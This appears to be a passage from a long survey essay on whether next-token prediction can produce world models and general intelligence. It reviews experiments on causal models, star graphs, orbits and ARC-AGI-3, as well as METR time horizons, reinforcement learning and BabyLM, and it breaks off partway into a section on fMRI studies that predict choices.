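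The transformer could still answer counterfactual questions about those 1,000 causal models. Its average error was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gave the average answer, and the number tokens went up in steps of 0.1. The training texts contained no answers to such questions about these models, so the transformer can't have memorised them. It must have worked out each model's structure from the data texts and applied an inference method it had learned from the other causal models.

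The evidence from inside the network is more mixed. Linear probes tried to read off each constant and weight, with a chance level of 33%. In the seventh of the twelve layers, their accuracy ranged from 45% to 100%, depending on which number they were reading. Butkus and Kriegeskorte also changed the internal activity so that a probe read one weight as 1 instead of 0, and the transformer's answers moved to the correct ones for the altered causal model. But they illustrate this with a single edit, in a layer where the probe for that weight was right only 40% of the time. (These figures come from a short version for a neuroscience conference. In the full version, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that statistical prediction "may be sufficient" for causal models to emerge.)

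The experiment refutes the strong claim that next-token training can never get past associations. But it used very helpful texts, which described interventions exactly and gave correct counterfactual answers for 58,000 causal models. A network may also learn something about causes and still rely on irrelevant parts of its input. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) reports that transformers trained on next-token prediction do not learn to use only the causally relevant earlier tokens. It also reports that the resulting errors on cases unlike the training data persist with more data and larger models, but that a modified training method fixes them.

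*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) examines whether a model can learn rules good enough to plan with. STRIPS is a notation for planning problems in which each action has preconditions and effects. For example, unlocking a door requires holding the key and leaves the door unlocked. The training data consisted only of sequences of action names, labelled as possible or impossible, and did not include facts such as who holds the key. To judge whether an action can come next, a model has to infer that such facts exist and find the most recent action that affected each one.

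The researchers tested transformers on five standard planning domains. The most successful design used a form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) that favours the most recent relevant action. It reached near-perfect accuracy in training and generalised well, while transformers with standard attention failed on sequences much longer than those in training. The researchers could also extract explicit rules from trained networks and give them to ordinary planning software, which then solved problems with new starting points and goals. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million starting points, so the networks could not have memorised them. These results are strong evidence that a hidden set of rules can be recovered from sequences alone, but the training data included sequences labelled as impossible, which helped a lot and which ordinary text rarely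 offers.

### The star graph

In the experiments above, a model could work out each token from what came before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which the right next token depends on where the text has to end. Their task uses a star graph, which has a start node with several arms, each a chain of numbered nodes. The text lists all the connections in random order, names the start and end nodes, and then gives the path between them.

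Suppose the arms are 7→12→40 and 7→31→5, and the path has to go from 7 to 5. The correct answer is 7, 31, 5. Working backwards from 5 gives this path without any choices, because only 31 leads to 5 and only 7 leads to 31. Working forwards from 7 requires choosing between 12 and 31, which may mean exploring both arms.

Models do not learn this method in standard training, because of teacher forcing. When the model has to predict the final 5, its input already contains the correct 31, so it can search the list for the connection that starts with 31 and copy the other number. This works for every node except the one right after the start, where there are several connections to choose from. The model quickly learns to copy, and the later nodes then no longer provide a training signal about how to plan.

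The model can now learn the backward method only from the first step, which is a very poor training signal for it. The model has to chain together several lookups, and if one of them is wrong, the answer is usually no better than a guess. The loss doesn't fall as the model gets closer to the right method. If a model had to choose among ten operations five times in a row, only one of the 100,000 combinations might lower the loss.

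Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as they would have by picking an arm at random, which is 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five. To confirm the explanation, the researchers gave the trained models a randomly chosen first step. The models nearly always followed the arm that step was on to its end, even when it was the wrong arm.

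This failure is easy to miss if accuracy is averaged over tokens. If there are five arms and four nodes after the start, a model that guesses the arm and copies the rest gets 80% of tokens right when it is given the true earlier nodes. It gets only 20% of complete paths right.

The same networks could solve the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the path backwards, so they were capable of the necessary lookups. The researchers also tried hiding the correct earlier nodes during training, which removed the chance to copy. The models then solved some of the easier graphs, but in most cases they could no longer fit even the training examples.

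*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the star graph as a proposed counterexample to the claim that next-token prediction is sufficient to learn any task. The star graph is evidence against that claim when the answer has to come first. As Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, it doesn't contradict Malach's theorem about learning from written steps, because their training texts never give the backward path before the answer.

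### Training models to look further ahead

In multi-token prediction, a model is trained to predict several upcoming tokens at each position, using a separate output for each. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, but used only the next-token output when the models wrote their answers, so the models generated text the same way as those trained on next-token prediction. On star graphs with two arms of five nodes, next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. Training models to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

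They explain this with a proof for a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest star graph, where the answer is the start node, one middle node and the end node. The additional output has to predict the end node, which trains the first layer to attend to that node. The second layer then only has to look up which node leads there. With next-token training alone, both layers must learn their parts of the method at the same time.

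Preventing copying explains only part of the benefit of multi-token training. Huang and colleagues also built a binary tree, in which the path branches at every step, so a model can't simply copy the next node. Next-token training improved with more data on this task, but multi-token training was still better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, predicting seven tokens at once raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

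*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a different task to next-token training. The model is also trained so that its internal state at each token can be used to predict its internal state at the next. A transformer can always look back at earlier tokens, so next-token training alone does little to make it keep a compact summary of the current situation, which the added task encourages. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model met both objectives perfectly, each internal state would contain all the information from earlier tokens that matters for predicting later ones.

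After training on 200,000 examples, their models solved close to 100% of star graphs in three shapes, the largest with seven arms. Multi-token prediction did not succeed on all three. On their version of Countdown, next-token training reached 33.1%, and next-latent prediction with one step of lookahead reached 54.8%. Multi-token prediction reached 39.2% with one step and 49.7% with four, and it surpassed next-latent prediction's one-step result only with eight, at 57.3%.

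They also tested models on taxi routes through Manhattan, where the hidden process is the street map. Every model, including the one with ordinary next-token training, always gave a legal turn as its most likely next token, but this test did not reveal the faults in the ordinary model's map. When the researchers replaced 75% of the turns with random detours, the ordinary model completed a valid route 85% of the time and the next-latent model 95%.

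### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for the same kind of hidden fault in a model of planetary motion. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws, turned the planets' coordinates into tokens and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. It predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

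To test what the model had learned, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance, $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$. A model that already represented these quantities should need few examples to learn to predict the force, but this model's predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different, physically meaningless one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not include distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

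Johannes Kepler predicted planetary positions from ellipses decades before Newton explained the orbits with forces. A model that continues ellipses accurately has the same low log loss as one that computes gravity, so training on next-position prediction does not favor Newton's method.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that much of the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the model started training with no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned this geometry only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not compute the distances needed to calculate gravity.

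Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. The resulting models fitted ellipses. They then restricted the model's input to the most recent positions, which are enough to calculate the next one over a short interval $\Delta t$:

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-\frac{GM}{\lVert\mathbf r_t\rVert^3}\,\mathbf r_t\,\Delta t^2$$

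Here $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun at step $t$, and $GM$ sets the strength of the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends its path towards the sun. With so little history to fit a curve to, the models developed internal representations of force.

So a general-purpose network can learn something like Newton's law by predicting positions. But Liu and colleagues chose the restriction knowing that Newton's law depends only on the present state, and a scientist facing an unknown law would not know which restriction to choose. Their solution also doesn't use tokens, so it is stronger evidence that prediction in general can lead to physical laws than that next-token prediction can.

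Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. They trained models further on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A transformer with Othello pretraining was no more consistent across games that had reached the same board than one without it (scores of 0.703 and 0.708, where 1 is perfect). It was also worse at telling different boards apart, particularly boards that allow the same next moves. This qualifies the successful probe results without contradicting them. The probes show that information about the board is present in the model, while these tests show whether the model relies on it when learning something new from a few examples.

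### The objective, the training method or the data

These failures could come from the objective (log loss on the next token), the training method (teacher forcing and small step-by-step adjustments), or the data. The objective is the best explanation for the orbits, because a model that fits ellipses can have the same loss as one that computes forces. It is a worse explanation for the star graph, where the correct method has the lowest next-token loss but training doesn't reach it. Guessing among five arms adds $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, to the loss on each path, while choosing the right arm adds almost nothing.

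Teacher forcing is part of the reason, since it makes copying possible. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, prevented copying by asking models for only the first node on the correct arm. They trained each model on arms of a single length and measured how many steps it could plan without writing any down. Their standard was generous, since they counted a model as successful if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of arms.

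| Model and setting | Most planning steps |
| --- | --- |
| 1.6-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, with further training | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o, with further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off | 7 |
| Best trained model, tested on longer arms than in its training | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the backward path | 20 (the most tried) |

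The small transformer succeeded at three steps, which shows that next-token training can discover a plan on this task. Copying cannot explain its failure at four steps, because there was nothing to copy. The all-or-nothing training signal is a more likely cause, and enormous increases in scale did surprisingly little to overcome it. Models that could not learn six-step problems directly could solve some of them after training on shorter ones, so discovering the method was harder for them than carrying it out.

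Changing only the data can also overcome the problem. Small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead when their training data mixed easy and hard problems (Saparov and colleagues, 2025, cited by Xu and colleagues). When the steps were written out, models learned the 20-step task in 20 training updates. In both cases the objective was still next-token prediction.

The kind of worked solution used in training also matters. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find the route with the lowest total weight through a layered network. Without worked solutions, a model trained on about 340,000 examples failed to generalize to the larger networks. The team then compared training on worked solutions from an efficient algorithm with training on longer ones that followed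 one route at a time and often backtracked. Given the same number of training tokens, models trained on the inefficient solutions did better on new problems, although they had seen fewer examples. Padding solutions with repeated steps did not help, so length alone does not explain the result. The backtracking solutions were apparently easier to learn because each step was more predictable from the text before it.

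Models can learn to solve star graphs that they fail on under ordinary training if the path is written backwards, which changes the data, or if they are trained to predict several tokens at once, which changes the objective. Because either change works, the success of one doesn't prove that what it changed was the only cause of the failure. The failure seems to require a combination of an answer that depends on unwritten steps, a training signal that covers one token at a time, and no easier problems to build on. The star graph results are therefore evidence against some ways of training on next-token prediction, but not all of them.

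### How far the results carry over to large models

Experiments on small tasks can refute universal claims about next-token prediction. A single transformer that answers new counterfactual questions disproves the claim that prediction never yields causal knowledge. Failure on a star graph shows that next-token training doesn't always learn what the network could represent. Neither result measures how often large models succeed or fail on ordinary problems.

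Star graphs are designed without the clues that most real problems contain. All the arms have the same length and shape, so only a full search does better than guessing. Text written by people contains easy and hard problems, partial solutions and many explanations, which may provide the gradual progression that helped the small models. Researchers have since found some planning inside large language models trained on such text. Xu and colleagues consider it an open question whether their limit applies to other kinds of reasoning. The limit also applies only when a model isn't allowed to write down its steps, and current systems usually do write them down.

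The favourable results come from Othello and four-variable causal models, which have fixed, simple rules, and the training texts contained everything needed to recover those rules. Human writing has many causes at once and omits much of the information about them, so these results are weak evidence that a model could recover human thought from text.

Improvements on small tasks can also shrink at larger scale. Next-latent prediction took models from guessing to near-perfect performance on star graphs. But when Teoh and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of web text, it raised average accuracy on a set of standard language tests only from 58.82% to 59.21%. These multiple-choice tests may require little planning, however, and 1.3 billion parameters is still small by current standards.

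## What large systems built on next-token prediction can do

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 began as next-token predictors, trained on far more text than the small models above. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored within two points of each other on a general index of ability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). But developers also train such systems with reinforcement learning and connect them to other software, so the systems' abilities alone don't show how much next-token prediction contributed.

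### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to try actions, work out what they do, discover what counts as winning and plan how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that when the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, people with no prior knowledge had solved all 135, while every leading AI model scored below 1%.

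The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a person, not just on how many games it solves. If a person needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the model needs $a$, the model gets $(h/a)^2$ for that level, up to a maximum of 1. If the person took 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The person used for comparison is the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people wouldn't score 100% either. OpenAI estimated from game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

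GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the program that connects a model to a task. A harness passes on each new state of the game, collects the model's move and controls how much of the earlier exchange the model receives again. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning between moves and summarised long histories.

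OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this account, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to everyone and were not developed for the benchmark.

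TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. In the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

Both harnesses ran the same trained model, so the 37-point gap comes from how much of its earlier work the model could recall. This resembles Malach's result that a weak predictor can compute far more if it writes down intermediate steps. In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for the games, such as "retract10 to2" for a planned change to one mechanism. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

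It is unclear how far this ability extends beyond ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports much smaller gains on a private set of puzzle games. When one of those games combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Training on similar puzzles could explain this, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company did that. Astra came out later, so the same doubt applies to it. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

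### Hard mathematics and long tasks

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, solved 38% of the Tier 4 problems, a record at the time, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, so Epoch AI checked whether that access affected the results. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others, so the model's record doesn't seem to come from OpenAI's access.

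These problems have answers that can be checked, and a model either finds them or doesn't. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, instead asks how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time it takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

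By this measure, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR can estimate a horizon precisely only if the model fails enough tasks, and Opus 4.6 failed too few. METR described its task set as "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

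The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. It is therefore much easier for a model's horizon to increase from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

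METR's original tasks also differ from ordinary work in ways that METR has acknowledged. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists these differences, including that a program can score every task, none involves dealing with other people or AI agents, and few penalise mistakes. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

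Records of real work show similar results. In October, OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own").

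In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from company data that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His extrapolations from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of this gap may arise because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

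### From a base model to a reasoning model

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. To turn it into a reasoning model, developers usually first train it on examples of instructions and good replies, often with worked solutions. This is still next-token prediction, but on a small, carefully chosen body of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores the model's attempts at problems.

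It is hard to tell from outside OpenAI how much each stage contributed to GPT-6 Astra. The stages' contributions are easier to separate in an older model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. The researchers rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a set format. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

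The training method also shows why it needs a good base model. It samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every answer in the group is wrong, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing about the problem. With 16 answers per group, a base model that solves a problem 10% of the time will have at least one correct answer in about 81% of groups. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, that falls to fewer than 2% of groups. Reinforcement learning of this kind could not start from a network with random parameters, because such a network would essentially never write a correct proof or a working program.

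### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning may have raised the score from 15.6% to 71.0% by teaching the model to solve new problems, or by making it reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other.

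| | One attempt | 64 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better at its first attempt, but the base model can solve more problems if it has enough attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The base models were also already fairly likely to produce the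 reasoning that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and can narrow the range of problems a model solves. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions, which is a form of next-token prediction, did add new abilities.

Pass@k gives a model credit for a right answer even if it got there by bad reasoning or luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on two years of AIME problems, even with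 1,024 attempts. But another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate those judgments were.

Another reply is that earlier studies stopped training too soon. In *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model with reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems. First-attempt scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The trained model also succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities, but the starting model had already learned from the worked solutions of a larger reasoning model, so its abilities did not come from pretraining on web text alone.

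Nobody knows exactly what was in the training data of the models in these studies. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning let the models solve more problems within 128 attempts, but only when the practice problems were slightly harder than those the models had already mastered. It could also get the models to apply a skill to another kind of story problem if about 1% of the pretraining data had been of that kind, but not if almost none had.

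These results are compatible. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model sometimes gets right, so short training on familiar problems mainly makes it more reliable. Longer training on suitably hard problems can teach the model to combine skills in ways the base model almost never would. In both cases, the model needs to have learned the individual skills in pretraining.

Pass@k overstates what base models can do alone. If a base model writes one correct solution among 128, someone or something still has to identify it. In the experiments, researchers do this with an answer key, which a user with a new problem doesn't have. Making the model likely to produce the correct solution is therefore a large practical gain, even if it isn't a new ability.

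Repeated sampling from one generation of models doesn't set a limit for the next. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times, and the share of problems solved at least once appeared to level off below 50%. Pooling runs from many models raised the share to 57%, and Epoch guessed that it would stay below 70% even with unlimited runs. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, but that result alone can't show whether better pretraining or more reinforcement learning was responsible.

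Systems like Astra can therefore test whether next-token prediction is a sufficient base for further training, but not whether it is sufficient by itself. If all such systems fell short of general intelligence, the cause could as easily be the reinforcement learning or the harness as the pretraining. A fair test of next-token prediction alone would need a base model of the same size, tested with the same memory and tools.

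### LeCun on learning from video

Yann LeCun thinks that neither more text nor more reinforcement learning will make language models generally intelligent. He left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which builds systems that learn world models from video and other sensory data. He has two main reasons besides his argument about compounding errors.

In his talks, LeCun compares the amount of information a child sees with the amount in a large language model's training text. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, which comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes. The training text is roughly the same size and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that a child learns how the physical world works from data that text mostly leaves out.

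His other reason is that nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, whereas a language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable and unimportant. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, converts video into an internal summary and predicts the missing parts of that summary instead of the pixels.

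The best demonstration is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video paired with the robots' movements. To plan, the model predicts the results of many possible movements and picks those that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. Robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data could then pick up and place unfamiliar objects, with success rates of 65% to 80%. This is impressive for so little robot data, but it is far from general intelligence.

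Proponents of language models can answer the argument about bytes by pointing to people blind from birth. These people receive almost none of this visual data but still develop normal general intelligence, although they learn about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement. In addition, neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a byte of video usually contains much less new information than a byte of text.

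The ARC-AGI-3 results bear more directly on LeCun's claim that planning requires a model of how actions change the world. ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models" and planning with them, which is strong evidence that systems built on token prediction can form at least some such models. The results don't settle the dispute about physical intelligence, because the games have simple grids and fixed rules, while a robot faces friction, noise and hidden objects. LeCun objects to predicting tokens, especially text tokens, rather than to prediction in general, since his own system also learns by prediction.

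### Marcus on reliability

METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about 16 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in May 2026, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that this horizon covers only software tasks and that, because it is based on 50% success, it ignores reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI.

Naam puts the same model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours. With horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%, $\beta$ in METR's curve is 1, and the odds of success on a task of $t$ hours are $16/t$. If the curve kept this shape, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 10 minutes. An employer might well want 99% success, but METR's tasks are not numerous or varied enough to confirm the 95% and 99% figures.

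The usual reply is that reliability is improving too, since the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. If both double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches 16 hours about eight months after the 50% horizon does, and the 95% horizon follows about nine months later. This projection holds only if the benchmark trend carries over to real work, but Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than that trend predicts. Tom's Hardware also describes even the best models of 2026 as far from consistently reliable at factual recall.

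Marcus also argues that much of the recent progress probably comes from symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from larger language models. He sees this as support for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and programs. Such tools clearly help. When researchers let Astra run code during ARC-AGI-3 games, it wrote a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of guards. A language model also multiplies large numbers more reliably by calling a calculator than by predicting the digits.

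But Astra got its scores of 62.7% and 99.9% without running any code, so tools do not fully explain its progress on unfamiliar problems. It used a symbolic shorthand for the games, but a trained network produced that shorthand as ordinary tokens, without a separate system of rules. Reinforcement learning may explain more of the progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, links rising spending on reinforcement learning to faster growth in the length of tasks models can complete, which now increases about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of total spending.

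### How much data a child needs

Children learn to speak from far less language than models are trained on. A child has usually heard fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from roughly as many words as a child encounters. Teams train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version, including transcribed speech and children's books. The organisers test the models on grammar and language understanding. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues report that the winning design outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate how children learn by ordering the text from simple to difficult, but this mostly didn't help.

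In the following year's competition, the best design combined next-token prediction with filling in hidden words, where the model can use the text on both sides of the gap. None of the entries that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' baselines. This counts slightly against LeCun's view, although still images with captions are a poor substitute for a child's experience, and the models were small.

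BabyLM shows that models can learn much of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, so the much larger training sets of commercial models must mostly contribute other things, such as knowledge of the world and problem-solving. No BabyLM model matches an ordinary thirteen-year-old in those areas.

Defenders of language models reply that a child doesn't start from random parameters. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and some of what a model learns in pretraining may correspond to what a child inherits. The comparison has limits, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far less than the web contains.

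Pretraining can also make later learning efficient. Astra needed on the order of trillions of tokens to become capable, but it then learned new games in fewer actions than most people. Whether the data gap counts against general intelligence therefore depends on the definition. Only the later efficiency matters if the definition requires just the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, but current models are far behind a child if it also counts the experience needed to acquire that ability.

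## fMRI studies that predict a choice before it is reported

The brain-scan objection depends mainly on one experiment and a few follow-ups. Chun Siong Soon, Marcel Brass, Hans-Jochen Heinze and John-Dylan Haynes reported the experiment in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2008. Libet had looked for signs that a movement was coming. Soon's team gave people two buttons and used fMRI to search the whole brain for signs of which button they would press, as well as signs of the coming movement.

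### The 2008 experiment

Participants lay in the scanner and watched a stream of letters that changed every 500 milliseconds. They were told to relax, press a button with the left or right index finger whenever they felt the urge, and remember which letter was on the screen when they decided. After each press, the screen showed the three most recent letters and an asterisk. Participants picked the letter they remembered, or the asterisk if that letter was missing. The letter gives the reported decision time to within about half a second. Frequent asterisks would have suggested that a participant was planning presses in advance.

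The researchers wanted people who pressed both buttons about equally often without being told to. This requirement ruled out 24 of 36 people, according to *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?* (Lages and Jaworska, 2012). The final analysis used 12 participants, who each completed ten runs of around ten choices. Lages and Jaworska later repeated the task without a scanner.

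Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, copied the decoding procedure for a replication and describe it in detail. The scanner records a separate signal from each of many small cubes of brain, called voxels, which were 3 millimetres across in the 2008 experiment. The analysis had four steps:

1. For each run, the researchers estimated the signal in every voxel at short intervals before and after the decision, once for all the left presses together and once for all the right presses.
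2. They took a ball of about 125 neighbouring voxels and recorded its left pattern and its right pattern at one moment, such as six seconds before the decision.
3. They trained a classifier on the patterns from nine runs and tested it on the remaining run, with each run serving as the test in turn.
4. They moved the ball to another position and started again, until they had covered the whole brain at every moment.

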